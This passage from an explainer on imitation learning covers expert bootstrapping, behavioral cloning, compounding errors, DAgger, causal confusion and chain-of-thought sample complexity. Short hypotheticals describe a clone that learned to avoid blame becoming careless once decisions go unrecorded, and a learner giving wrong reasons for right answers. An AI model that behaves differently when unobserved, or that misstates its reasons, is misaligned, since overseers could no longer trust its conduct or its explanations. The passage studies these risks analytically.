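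Goldberg's explanation is that people are inconsistent. They get tired, bored or distracted, and they rate the same case differently on different days. The model keeps the expert's usual way of weighing the cues and drops the random variation. An equation from earlier research on judgment separates these effects:

$$r_{\text{expert}} = G R_e R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

$$r_{\text{model}} = G R_e$$

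Here $r$ is the correlation between the expert's ratings and the true outcome. $R_e$ measures how well the best possible weighted sum of the cues predicts that outcome, and $R_s$ measures how well a weighted sum predicts the expert's ratings. $G$ is the agreement between those two weighted sums. $C$ measures valid knowledge that the expert has and the model leaves out, for example that two test scores mean something only in combination.

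For Goldberg's average psychologist, $G$ was 0.68, $R_e$ was 0.46, $R_s$ was 0.77 and $C$ was 0.08. The model's accuracy is therefore 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. For the psychologist, the first term falls to 0.24 because $R_s$ is less than 1, and the second term adds back about 0.05. So the psychologists knew something their models didn't capture, but it added less accuracy than their inconsistency removed.

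If inconsistency is the problem, averaging many experts' judgments should also fix it, and it did. The average rating of all 29 psychologists had a correlation of 0.35 with the diagnoses, slightly better than the 0.33 for a model of that average. A hospital with several nurses could get much of the benefit by averaging their judgments, but they would all have to assess every patient.

Neither method corrects a mistake that the experts make consistently. When the true outcomes are known, learning from them directly works better. The weighted sum that best predicted the actual diagnoses had a correlation of 0.46 with them, higher than any of the psychologists or their models achieved. Goldberg proposed modeling the expert for cases where nobody has a reliable record of the right answers, as is often true when someone is trying to copy good judgment.

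### Does this work for real experts?

Later reviews confirm that models usually outperform the people they copy. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) combined results from 259 task settings and found an average correlation with the truth of 0.55 for people and an estimated 0.64 for models of those people. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) found that models did better in 42 of 52 tasks, with an average gain of 0.07.

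However, the gain was only 0.03 for experts, compared with 0.12 for novices. Kaufmann and Wittmann do not consider this clear evidence that expertise matters, because the estimates are imprecise. But Karelaia and Hogarth also found a smaller advantage over more experienced judges, and over people who had to find the cues themselves instead of reading them off a sheet. In their data, $C$ averaged 0.17 for experts and 0.03 for novices. Experts may combine cues in ways that a weighted sum can't represent, or use information that the researchers didn't record.

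A linear model of the triage nurse's judgments, based on temperature and pulse, would remove the effects of a long shift, but also anything the nurse notices in a patient's appearance. A more flexible model with richer input could keep more of what the nurse knows, but it could also copy more of the nurse's random errors.

A model can outperform the expert it copies without having captured the expert's skill at weighing evidence, and most of the improvement may come from consistency. *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency* (Yu and Kuncel, 2020) compared experts' hiring judgments with formulas that used random weights. In three datasets covering 847 people, formulas that applied the same random weights consistently were reliably more accurate than the experts.

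Dawes argues that experts are good at choosing and describing the relevant information but poor at combining it, which also fits the soybean results. He cites a study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. The doctors' overall ratings of severity were almost unrelated to how long the patients lived, but the individual features they recorded did predict survival when a statistical model combined them. A formula that only copied the overall ratings would have lost that information.

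### Cloning pilots

Behavioral cloning developed as a way to capture physical skills. *Building symbolic representations of intuitive real-time skills from performance data* (Michie and Camacho, 1994) starts from the premise that people with such skills ordinarily can't explain them. It calls the rules that a program learned from recorded performances "clones."

In the best-known example, *Learning to Fly*, Sammut, Hurst and colleagues (1992) modified a flight simulator to log a pilot's actions. *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001) gives the details. Three people each flew the same route 30 times, from takeoff through two turns to landing, logging about 90,000 events in total. The researchers divided the route into seven stages. For each pilot and each stage, a program learned separate rules for the elevator, rollers, thrust and flaps.

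One of the rules for takeoff is to pull back on the stick until the nose reaches an elevation of 4. Because the controls respond with a delay, the nose usually keeps rising to about 11, which is close to where the pilot usually had it. A pilot asked to state a rule would probably name the angle they were aiming for. A program that followed that rule literally would pull back for too long and overshoot.

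The clones also flew more smoothly than their teachers, which the researchers called a "clean-up effect." The pilots' logs were full of slips, corrections and moments of inattention. The learning program removed decision-tree branches that too few examples supported, so the clones did not copy many of these errors. Goldberg found the same advantage in models of psychologists, although those models were weighted sums and much simpler than the flight rules.

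The flight experiments did not compare the clones with pilots' stated rules, so they don't show how such rules would have performed. The researchers also supplied a good deal of explicit knowledge. They told the program where each stage began and hand-wrote the code for switching between stages.

Bain and Sammut describe another approach that relied on experts' words and controlled the same simulated aircraft. An expert rated from 0 to 1 how strongly each control affects each goal, rather than stating rules. A program used the ratings to plan responses to many situations, including ones in which a control had failed, and then compressed the plans into rules. Lavrac and Mozetic helped build KARDIO, a system for reading heart traces, in a similar way. Its developers wrote a model of the heart's electrical activity and used it to generate 140,966 patterns covering 2,419 combinations of heart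 rhythm disorders, probably more combinations than any hospital has on record. A learning program then turned the patterns into compact diagnostic rules.

Both systems suggest that experts who can't give accurate rules for their own decisions may still be able to describe how an airplane or a heart works, and that this description can be more useful than their rules.

### How far the comparison reaches

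These experiments favor cases over stated rules, but the only explanations they tested were general rules. Such rules were harder for the pathologists and students to give than what they noticed about one plant or one lecturer. No one recorded them thinking aloud as they worked, and no learner received both the decisions and the reasons for each case, as it would in explanation imitation. Adding an expert's reasons for each case could still work better than using the decisions alone, even if the expert's general rules work worse.

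The soybean and lecturer experiments also tested their rules on the same kinds of cases that the learners had trained on, which favors induction. One of the induced soybean rules diagnoses purple seed stain in any plant with normal leaves and abnormal seeds of normal size, whatever color the seeds are. That was good enough for the diseases in the data, but the rule would give the same diagnosis if a new disease damaged the seeds and spared the leaves. A grower who had heard from a pathologist that purple seed stain turns the seeds purple would know that something else was wrong.

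## What goes wrong when a learner sees only the actions?

The induced rule for purple seed stain passed its test because the test plants resembled the training plants. Like that rule, a clone of a pilot or a nurse can fail on a new kind of case. But while a plant classifier's answer doesn't affect which plant comes next, a clone that flies an aircraft or looks after a patient overnight partly determines the situations it will face. After a mistake, it may face situations that the expert never demonstrated.

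### How small mistakes compound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that a clone's losses can grow with the square of the length of the task. Suppose that at each step the clone has a probability $e$ of choosing a different action from the expert, measured in the situations the expert reaches. For a task of $T$ steps, each costing between 0 and 1, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the result as

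$$\text{clone's expected cost} \le \text{expert's expected cost} + T^2 e$$

One factor of $T$ comes from the number of chances to make a mistake, and the other from the number of later steps each mistake can spoil.

For example, imagine an expert who always drives in the right-hand lane of a two-lane road. The clone has learned only to stay in whatever lane it is in, and at each step it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of drifting into the other lane. No demonstration covers getting back, so it stays in the wrong lane until another slip happens to return it. Over 100 steps it has about a 10% chance of drifting, and a drift costs about 50 steps on average, so the expected loss is about 5 steps. Ross and colleagues quote an exact formula for an equivalent problem:

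$$\frac{T}{2}-\frac{1-(1-2e)^{T+1}}{4e}+\frac{1}{2}$$

| Steps in the task | Expected slips | Expected steps in the wrong lane | Upper bound, $T^2e$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.7 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 284 | 1,000 |

A clone that agrees with the expert 99.9% of the time on recorded drives would therefore spend more than a quarter of a long drive in the wrong lane.

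A copy of the triage nurse mostly avoids this problem, because sending one patient home hardly changes who arrives next. The problem does affect a copy of a nurse who adjusts a patient's fluids through the night, because each adjustment changes the patient's condition an hour later.

### Asking the expert about the learner's own mistakes

More demonstrations may not help. Ross and colleagues trained a program to steer in the racing game Super Tux Kart by imitating a human expert. The track floats in space, so a kart can fall off. The program kept falling off no matter how many laps it trained on, because the expert's laps were all very similar and contained few examples of recovering from mistakes.

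Their remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It first trains a clone on the expert's demonstrations as usual. The clone then does the task, and the expert says what they would have done in each situation the clone reached. The program adds these answers to all the earlier data, trains a new clone and repeats the process. After 15 rounds, the kart never fell off the track.

The gap in the demonstrations is easier to see in Super Mario Bros. The expert, a planning program, always jumped over obstacles from a distance, so the ordinary clone never saw what to do right next to one and often got stuck there. With DAgger, the clone reached those positions during training and learned to get out of them. DAgger helped less in a handwriting task, where a mistake only gave the program a wrong previous letter, and accuracy rose from 83.6% to 85.5%.

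DAgger's guarantee depends on how easily the expert could recover from the clone's mistakes. Let $u$ be the largest loss that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. A clone that errs with probability $e$ in the situations it reaches itself loses at most $uTe$. On the two-lane road, an expert could steer back almost at once, so $u$ is about 1 and the bound for 100 steps falls from 10 to 0.1. If one mistake can ruin everything that follows, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the guarantee is no better than before.

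DAgger also needs an expert available throughout training, and it has to let the clone make mistakes. That's fine in a video game, but a hospital can't let a clone make mistakes with patients so that a nurse can show it how to correct them. And DAgger is still action imitation, since the expert says what to do in each new situation but not why.

### When the quadratic bound is too pessimistic

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that ordinary cloning can do much better than suggested by the quadratic bound, which researchers had long taken as a reason to consult the expert during training. The paper analyzes cloning with the logarithmic loss, the objective used in the triage example and in training language models to predict text.

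Their proof counts whole runs instead of steps. Suppose the expert always does the same thing in the same situation. Until the clone first departs from what the expert would do, its run looks just like one of the expert's. The chance that it departs at some point is therefore the same whether one measures it along the expert's runs or the clone's. The clone can lose at most that chance times $R$, the largest total reward a run can earn. With $n$ demonstrations and a finite set $\Pi$ of policies to choose from, the following holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

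$$\text{clone's shortfall} \le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Task length appears only through $R$. If each step can earn up to 1, then $R$ equals $T$, and the shortfall grows in proportion to $T$ instead of $T^2$. This is consistent with the two-lane road example, which kept the clone's error rate fixed as the drive got longer. A longer demonstration also gives the learner more to learn from, so the share of runs that contain a slip need not rise.

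The improvement depends on demanding conditions. The set $\Pi$ has to contain the expert's policy, the clone has to use the same adjustable numbers at every step, as nearly all practical systems do, and the expert has to be consistent. If the expert is inconsistent, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with $T^2$, unless mistakes are easy to recover from. Goldberg's psychologists were inconsistent in this way, since they judged the same case differently on different days.

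In their experiments, Foster and colleagues ensured that $\Pi$ contained the expert by using a neural network as the expert and training a clone with the same architecture. The clone's shortfall did not grow with the length of the task in simulated walking or an Atari game, but it did in a task of closing brackets in the right order, where longer strings required a more complex expert. No one can ensure that $\Pi$ contains a human nurse's policy. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) points out that when $\Pi$ does not contain the expert's policy, neither a better algorithm nor more computation can remove the resulting error.

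The result also applies poorly to robots, according to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025). A clone can match "home" or "keep" exactly, but it will always get a steering angle slightly wrong. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that losses can then grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the machine it controls is stable, because of feedback between the machine and the imperfect clone. This is a worst case, and the walking task, which also had continuous actions, showed no sign of it. Expert data that cover a wide range of situations prevent this growth.

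Another common remedy is to have the robot commit to several actions at a time, which gives it fewer decisions to get wrong. Researchers have not settled how much of the benefit comes from having fewer decisions. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) uses a variant of DAgger to test whether this is the main reason the remedy helps.

### Copying the brake light instead of the driver

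A clone can also learn to take the right actions for the wrong reasons. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a neural network that learns to drive from images of the road and the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. A driver who is braking now was usually braking a moment ago, so the light predicts braking in the recordings. The network can therefore do well in training by braking only when the light is on. When it drives the car itself, it never brakes, because the light stays off until the car brakes. If someone covered the dashboard in the training images, the network would have to learn to watch for pedestrians.

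Causal confusion means mistaking something that accompanies the expert's action for its cause. One symptom is that extra information makes a clone worse. De Haan and colleagues showed this by displaying the player's previous action as a number in the corner of several Atari games. In Pong, the clone given the number predicted the expert's moves better in recordings it hadn't trained on, but scored fewer points when it played.

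They also cite another team's results from driving in the video game GTA V. One clone received an overhead view of the road, and the other also received its car's recent positions.

| | With the car's past positions | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on unseen recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

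The collision counts varied widely, but an overseer who checked only the first row would have chosen the worse driver. Testing a clone on more of the expert's recordings can't reveal the problem, because the misleading pattern is in those recordings too.

Switching the brake light on and off by hand would quickly show that it doesn't affect the driver's behavior. De Haan and colleagues automated this kind of experiment. They trained a single network that could act on any subset of its inputs, then looked for the subset that matched the true causes. They did this either by asking the expert about the situations where the network's actions varied most across subsets, or by trying out different subsets and comparing the total reward. In two simple control tasks, the trial runs identified the right causes within tens of episodes. Asking the expert also helped in those tasks and took far fewer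 questions than DAgger, but it didn't work in the Atari games. They have not shown that the method works in realistic driving.

*GABRIL* (2025) records where the expert looks during demonstrations and uses this gaze data in training to steer the clone away from misleading cues. Gaze is a useful middle ground between actions and explanations, since experts can supply it without putting anything into words. However, it shows only where they looked, not what they noticed. A nurse who looks at a patient's face could be checking its color or its expression.

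Large modern robot models still have this problem. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) cites work in which general-purpose robot policies tied their actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignored their instructions. It also describes an "inertia problem" in driving, where a clone that receives its own speed as an input learns that a stopped car stays stopped. Researchers have found fixes for individual cases, but no one has shown that a fix for one case works for another.

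Some researchers attribute these failures to feedback between a clone and its surroundings, as in compounding error, and deny that confusion about causes is a separate problem. Either way, more data does not always fix them. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* describes a case in which part of a model can match its training target exactly by copying one of its inputs. Extra examples can't discourage this copying, because it is the correct solution to the training problem.

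### A cue missing from the record

In the braking example, the pedestrian is visible in the images, but sometimes the real cause of the expert's action is missing from the learner's input. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) treats this as a problem of hidden confounders, which are unrecorded factors that affect both what the expert does and what the learner sees.

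Suppose the nurse keeps ten of the 100 patients with identical readings because those ten are pale. A clone that keeps each patient with a probability of 10% will, on average, keep one of the ten pale patients and nine of the 90 others. On average, it will match the nurse's admission rate but send home nine of the ten patients the nurse was worried about.

The next decision can make things worse. Suppose the nurse ordered a blood transfusion for most of the patients kept in this way. The clone learns that "keep," for a patient with normal readings, usually comes before a transfusion. The nurse's "keep" was evidence that the patient was pale, but the clone chooses "keep" by chance, so its patient is no more likely to be pale than anyone else. The clone may still order a transfusion, as if it had seen that the patient was pale. *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation* (Ortega, 2026)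 proposes a rule to prevent this error: an agent should treat its own actions as interventions and learn only from how the world responds to them. A clone that followed this rule would still not know which patients were pale, but it would not treat its own choice of "keep" as evidence that a patient was.

A learner that imitates explanations could make the same mistake if it wrote "don't like that color" at random and then treated its own remark as a fact about the patient.

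DAgger doesn't solve the problem either. The nurse could look at the patients and correct the clone's decisions, but the clone would still see 100 identical records with different answers attached.

A learner that sees only the actions also can't tell whether the records are missing something. If a nurse keeps ten of 100 patients whose records look identical, the nurse may have noticed something or may have been inconsistent after a long shift. Smoothing out such variation helped Goldberg's models, but here it would send all 100 patients home. Even from an incomplete remark such as "don't like that color", the hospital could learn that it should record what patients look like.

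### Many reasons fit the same actions

These failures all occur because a record of actions is consistent with many different reasons for them. The brake light and the pedestrian both explained the driver's braking. Actions can also be consistent with several motives. Suppose the nurse has kept every patient with a high fever. The nurse may have wanted to protect them, followed a hospital rule, or feared being blamed if one of them collapsed at home. A clone that acted on any of these motives would match every record.

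The motives lead to different decisions only in unfamiliar situations. If a dangerous new disease causes no fever, a clone that has learned to protect patients has a reason to look for other signs, while a clone that has learned the rule sends the patients home. If the hospital stops recording who made each decision, a clone that has learned to avoid blame may stop being careful. More records of feverish patients would not help anyone tell these clones apart beforehand.

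Learning theory's guarantees don't cover situations the expert never encounters. The bound from Foster and colleagues applies to an imitator working on the same task in the same environment as the expert. By that standard, two policies are equally good if they agree wherever the expert goes, even if they would act very differently elsewhere. This matters for Cohen and Hutter's argument that an imitator would not accept human extinction. No human has ever had total control over humanity, so no demonstration shows what a person would do with it. The argument therefore holds only if the imitator has learned people's motives, or at least something that leads to the same choices in that position.

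Broader data can help developers distinguish motives that look the same in a single hospital's records, though. If nurses at some hospitals keep feverish patients even without a rule about fevers, the rule becomes a less likely explanation. Records from different seasons and from nurses who work under different managers would help in the same way.

Pretraining can help too. Training on a lot of text about nursing gives a language model some basis for predicting that nurses care about their patients, and a learner that starts with fewer plausible policies needs fewer demonstrations to choose among them. But these predictions come from what people write about nurses, which may differ from what motivates a particular nurse. Size and general training also don't remove every shortcut, as the robot policies that ignored instructions show.

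Developers can also create situations in which the possible reasons lead to different actions. Foster and colleagues construct an artificial example in which an expert follows one of two policies, and one state that the expert never visits would reveal which. Cloning gets no data from this state, and neither does DAgger, which doesn't explore deliberately. An algorithm that goes straight to that state can identify the expert's policy almost immediately. A hospital could do something similar by showing the nurse invented cases, such as a patient with no fever but other worrying signs.

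A special case can separate cues that otherwise always occur together, but only if someone has thought to test for them. A stated reason might distinguish the cues without a special case. Researchers have tried this with agents trained in simulated worlds and with language models, in one case using preferences about cheese.

### Can an imitator learn to keep learning?

An expert can learn from an unfamiliar situation. Steven Byrnes (2026) argues in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* that imitation cannot pass on this ability.

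Byrnes imagines a learning program that starts by playing the Atari game Breakout at random and improves over a million rounds of practice. Developers train a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, to predict the program's next move throughout this process. They then freeze the transformer's weights, the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned, and have it take over the playing. The original program would keep improving and might discover strategies that no one had shown it, but Byrnes expects that the frozen transformer would not.

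This is because the original program learned by changing its weights millions of times, and the transformer would have to reproduce the effects of those changes using only its temporary internal activity. Byrnes accepts that an ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could do this, and that real models can imitate a few steps of learning. A model might also imitate a person who has just spent a month learning category theory, a branch of mathematics. But Byrnes doubts that it could imitate the process of learning well enough to master a field absent from its training data.

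One of several readers who objected argued that a language model can write notes and read them back, so it is not limited to what it can work out in a single pass through the network. This reader thought the problem might be that people rarely write down how they learn. If so, recording experts' reasoning could help, and imitating explanations would have an advantage over imitating actions.

Byrnes disagrees. In another thought experiment, a model that has never encountered linear algebra receives a pile of textbooks on it. Byrnes predicts that the model could not build on them, because each time it produced a word it would look at the books "with fresh eyes" and find them unintelligible. It would have the same trouble with its own notes. Byrnes thinks that adding the working notes of the mathematicians who invented the subject wouldn't help either. However, Byrnes says no one has run this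 experiment, and the reader who raised the objection still thinks a model could learn to write notes that it would understand later.

Another reader argued that the limit comes from the transformer's design, not from imitation. A network that carries a large, changing internal state from one step to the next could in principle copy a learning process. One commenter reported a small example in which a network of this type learned to imitate a standard method for choosing among options with unknown payoffs. It trained on sequences of 50 choices and kept learning successfully up to the 100th. That method needs only a running tally for each option, so it is much easier to copy than a program that adjusts millions of weights.

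Readers also pointed to research in which transformers trained on the learning histories of other programs seemed to have learned how to learn. Byrnes replied that the transformers might only have copied strategies that those programs eventually found. The reader who had cited one disputed result agreed that its graph didn't show a transformer outperforming the best play it had seen, but still thought that other work in the area was promising. As a better test, Byrnes suggested cutting off the histories well before the original program stops improving and seeing whether the transformer improves beyond that point.

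Other researchers are more optimistic about continual learning in general. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that notes and longer memories will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027 without any change to the weights. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, as saying that the problem may not be as difficult as it seems. Byrnes could accept a solution that keeps updating the model's weights, because the ability to learn would then come from the updating procedure rather than from imitation.

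But in that case, the demonstrations would no longer determine how the system develops. It might begin as a good copy of a careful nurse and then learn things on the job that the nurse would not have learned. A hospital could avoid this by freezing the copy and retraining it every month on the nurse's latest decisions. But when a new disease arrived, the copy would be up to a month behind the nurse, and the hospital would always need the nurse to keep making decisions for it to learn from.

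## How much can seeing the reasoning help, in theory?

When several rules fit an expert's decisions, the expert's reasoning may reveal which one the expert used. Learning theorists have worked out how many training examples this can save by comparing two learners. One sees only each input and its final answer, which is outcome-only supervision (papers call it end-to-end supervision). The other also sees the intermediate steps. Both take the same test, which counts only final answers.

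### The formal comparison

*A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) introduced the standard setup. A fixed rule takes a string of symbols and adds one symbol to the end, then does the same with the longer string. After $T$ steps it stops, and the last symbol is the answer. Language models write text in much the same way. In the triage example, the starting string is the patient's chart, the added symbols are the nurse's reasoning, and the last one is "home" or "keep." The learner starts with a class of candidate rules and has to find one that gives the right answers.

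The sample complexity of a problem is the number of training examples a learner needs to get its error rate on new cases below a chosen level, with a chosen confidence. It depends on how varied the candidate rules are. The VC dimension measures this variety as the largest number of cases for which the rules can produce every pattern of yes-or-no answers.

Suppose every candidate rule has the form "keep anyone above a certain temperature." For any one patient, some rule says "keep" and another says "home." But if two patients have different temperatures, no rule keeps the cooler one and sends the hotter one home, so the VC dimension is 1. Rules that also use pulse and age can produce more patterns, and a learner needs more examples to choose among them. For ordinary yes-or-no problems, the number of examples needed is, up to a constant factor,

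$$\frac{d+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

where $d$ is the VC dimension, $\varepsilon$ is the error rate allowed and $\delta$ is the allowed chance of missing that target.

### Does longer reasoning take more examples?

Joshi and colleagues showed that when the learner sees only outcomes, the number of examples needed grows at most linearly with $T$, and that for some classes it does grow that fast. When the learner sees the steps, the number grows at most logarithmically with $T$. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) improved this second result, showing that for any class with a finite VC dimension, the number does not depend on $T$ at all. It also showed that with outcomes alone, almost any growth rate between constant and linear can occur, depending on the class.

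One of their constructions shows where the difference comes from. Each rule contains a secret sequence of 0s and 1s. If the string so far matches the start of the secret, the rule writes the secret's next digit. Otherwise, it writes 0. Suppose the secret begins 00001011 and the rule runs for four steps.

| Starting string | Steps written | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1 |
| 00 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0 |
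| 000 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| 0000 | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1 |

The four answers are four different digits of the secret, so a learner that sees only answers has to learn each digit separately. With 100 steps, it would have to learn 100 digits. A learner that sees the steps can read all four answers from the bottom row. Hanneke and colleagues get slower growth rates by restricting where the secret can contain a 1.

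A chain of $T$ steps shows the learner $T$ applications of the one rule it has to learn. If each step used a different rule, the number of training examples needed would grow in proportion to $T$, even if the learner saw every step. The single-rule assumption suits language models, which use the same weights to generate every word.

Later work has made this result more precise. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (Li, 2026) proved that learning to reproduce a whole chain takes no more examples than learning a single step, up to a constant factor. Li's method is far too slow to use. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser, 2026) matches its sample efficiency for two-symbol alphabets with a simple method, which trains several models on random resamples of the data and has them vote on each symbol.

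All these results assume that the same input always leads to the same reasoning. People are less consistent, as Goldberg found with psychologists. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel, 2026) studies rules that choose each symbol at random, with probabilities that depend on the string so far. A chain then shows only one random draw at each step, and the number of examples needed can grow in proportion to the chain's length even when the learner sees the whole chain. Seeing the steps can still help a lot. For one simple class of rules that use the last $d$ symbols, with chains of $d^2$ steps, the number of examples needed is roughly proportional to $d$ when the learner sees the steps and to $d^2$ when it doesn't.

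Length here means the number of steps in the reasoning about one case, not the length of a task as in the results on compounding errors. For example, these theorems apply to a nurse's 50 words of reasoning about one patient, not to 50 decisions she makes over a night. They also assume that new patients come from the same population as the training patients, so they don't rule out compounding errors.

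Seeing the steps can also save computing time, which Joshi and colleagues consider perhaps its biggest advantage. They study rules that choose each symbol by comparing a weighted sum of recent symbols with a threshold. A computer can find a good rule of this kind quickly if it sees the steps, but no efficient method can find one from the answers alone if standard cryptographic assumptions hold, such as that RSA encryption is hard to break. The answers may contain enough information to identify a good rule, but finding it would take too long.

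### What is one explanation worth?

The results on length don't distinguish a revealing explanation from an empty one. Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, measure how much an explanation adds. In their framework, each candidate rule $h$ takes an input and produces both an explanation and an answer. The expert's rule is $h_\star$. The chain-of-thought information at error level $\varepsilon$ is

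$$I(\varepsilon)=\min_{h\,:\,\mathrm{error}(h)>\varepsilon}\; -\ln \Pr\big[h \text{ and } h_\star \text{ give the same explanation and the same answer}\big]$$

The minimum is over all rules whose answers are wrong too often to accept. The rule whose explanation and answer both match the expert's most often determines the minimum, because it is the hardest to distinguish from the expert's rule. The information is about 0.01 if that rule matches on both in 99% of cases, and about 0.5 if it does so in 61%.

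For a finite class $H$ containing $|H|$ rules, a learner that picks any rule matching all the explanations and answers it has seen needs at most this many examples:

$$m=\frac{\ln|H|+\ln(1/\delta)}{I(\varepsilon)}$$

An unacceptable rule matches one random example with probability at most $e^{-I}$, so it matches all $m$ examples with probability at most $e^{-mI}$. The chance that any unacceptable rule among the $|H|$ rules does so is at most $|H|e^{-mI}$, and setting this equal to $\delta$ gives the formula. The standard bound for outcome-only supervision has $\varepsilon$ in place of $I(\varepsilon)$.

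Suppose there are a million candidate triage rules and the hospital will accept errors on 1% of patients. If we leave out the confidence term $\ln(1/\delta)$, the numerator is $\ln(1{,}000{,}000)$, or about 13.8.

| Training data | Calculation | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions only | 13.8 / 0.01 | about 1,380 |
| Decisions and explanations, with information of 0.5 | 13.8 / 0.5 | about 28 |

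One explained decision is therefore worth about 50 unexplained ones. Adding the term for 95% confidence raises the number of decisions needed to about 1,680 without explanations and 34 with them. The gain is this large because a rule that decides wrongly for just over 1% of patients gets either the explanation or the decision wrong for at least 39% of all patients.

A hospital usually has many recorded decisions and few explanations. For mixed data, Altabaa and colleagues replace the bottom of the fraction with $\gamma\varepsilon+I(\varepsilon)$, where $\gamma$ is the number of unexplained decisions for each explained one. If $\gamma$ is 50, the hospital would need about 14 explained decisions and 690 unexplained ones, which could save a lot of interviewing.

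They tested the theory on two kinds of simulated rule. One was a finite automaton, a simple machine that reads a string of symbols, moves from state to state as it reads, and accepts or rejects the string at the end. Its "explanation" was the list of states it passed through. For strings of ten symbols, the theory predicted that seeing the states would cut the number of examples needed to learn the machine perfectly by a factor of about 600. In the simulations, the number fell by a factor of between 100 and 1,000. Most of the information came from the early part of the list, so showing the learner more of it helped less and less.

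The other kind of rule generated 16 symbols one at a time, each from a weighted sum of the previous eight. For this rule, the theory predicted a sixfold saving, and the simulations showed about a fivefold one. The large difference between the two cases suggests that explanations have no typical value. The automaton's list of states is unusually revealing, since it records exactly what the machine did at every step. The researchers could calculate the information only because they had chosen the true rule themselves, which a hospital studying its nurses can't do.

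### What if the explanation omits the deciding factor?

Altabaa and colleagues do not analyze this case, but an answer follows from their definition. Suppose the expert's decisions depend on a factor that the explanations never mention. The class may then contain a rival rule that treats this factor differently and still writes exactly the same explanations. Only the answers can separate the two rules. If the rival's answers are wrong just over $\varepsilon$ of the time, then

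$$\Pr[\text{same explanation and same answer}]=\Pr[\text{same answer}]\approx 1-\varepsilon$$

and the information falls to $-\ln(1-\varepsilon)$. For an error rate of 1%, that is about 0.01, so the bound goes back up to about 1,380 examples and the advantage of seeing explanations disappears.

One rival rule of this kind is enough, because the information depends on the rule that is hardest to eliminate. Altabaa and colleagues get the same value for explanations unrelated to the answers. By this inference, an explanation can describe everything except the deciding factor accurately and in detail and still give no better bound than an unrelated one.

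Suppose the hospital's records include photographs, and the nurse keeps patients who look pale but writes only about temperature and pulse. A rival rule is to keep patients who are sweating. Most pale patients are also sweating, so the two rules disagree about only 1% of patients. A nurse following either rule would write "temp's fine, pulse okay" every time. The learner can tell the rules apart only from the nurse's decisions about that 1%, which are also available in action imitation. The surgeons skipped most of their decision steps while teaching, which suggests that gaps like this are common.

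The bound somewhat overstates the loss, because the notes would still quickly eliminate rules that treat temperature or pulse wrongly. If 1,000 of the million rules differ only in how they treat appearance, the learner has to choose among those 1,000 using decisions, which takes about $\ln(1{,}000)/0.01$, or 690 examples. The notes would then halve the number of examples instead of cutting it 50-fold.

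The omission would also matter less if the hospital accepted more errors. If appearance changes the decision for 3% of patients and the hospital accepts errors on 5%, a rule that leaves out appearance can still pass. But those 3% may be the patients the hospital most needs to keep.

The nurse could restore most of the advantage by mentioning color even when it is normal. If the nurse comments on color for 40% of patients, and a nurse following the rival rule would have commented on sweat instead, the explanations differ for at least 40% of patients. That brings the information for this pair of rules back to about 0.5. If the nurse mentions color only when it decides the case, the explanations differ for only a few patients. This is another reason to prefer think-aloud records, since a nurse thinking aloud is more likely to say "color's fine" than one justifying a decision afterwards.

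### Does the reasoning have to be what produced the answer?

Hanneke and colleagues compare seeing the steps to watching a master mathematician at work, including the false starts and abandoned approaches, rather than seeing only the finished theorems and polished proofs. In their setup, the steps shown produce the answer, because the rule generates each step from the previous ones. A justification that a nurse writes after deciding is more like the polished proof. Their theorem doesn't apply to such a justification, because the decision didn't depend on those words.

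The framework of Altabaa and colleagues is less strict. It requires only that some rule in the class produce both the expert's explanations and the expert's answers. In principle, even a false explanation could help. Suppose the nurse wrongly cites the pulse whenever a patient looks pale. A learner with photographs could use those notes to learn that paleness matters. It would then make the right decisions but give the wrong reason for them. The test counts only final answers, so this learner would get a perfect score. A good result in this theory is therefore not evidence of faithful reasoning.

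Training on explanations can do harm if no rule in the class can produce both the explanations and the answers. Altabaa and colleagues describe a case in which some rule gets every answer right but no rule reproduces any of the explanations. If a learner picks the rule with the fewest mismatches, and an example counts as a mismatch when either the explanation or the answer is wrong, then every rule does equally badly and the learner has no basis for choosing. A learner that ignored the explanations would find a good rule. Something similar could happen if a hospital's notes came from a standard template that had little to do with the patient.

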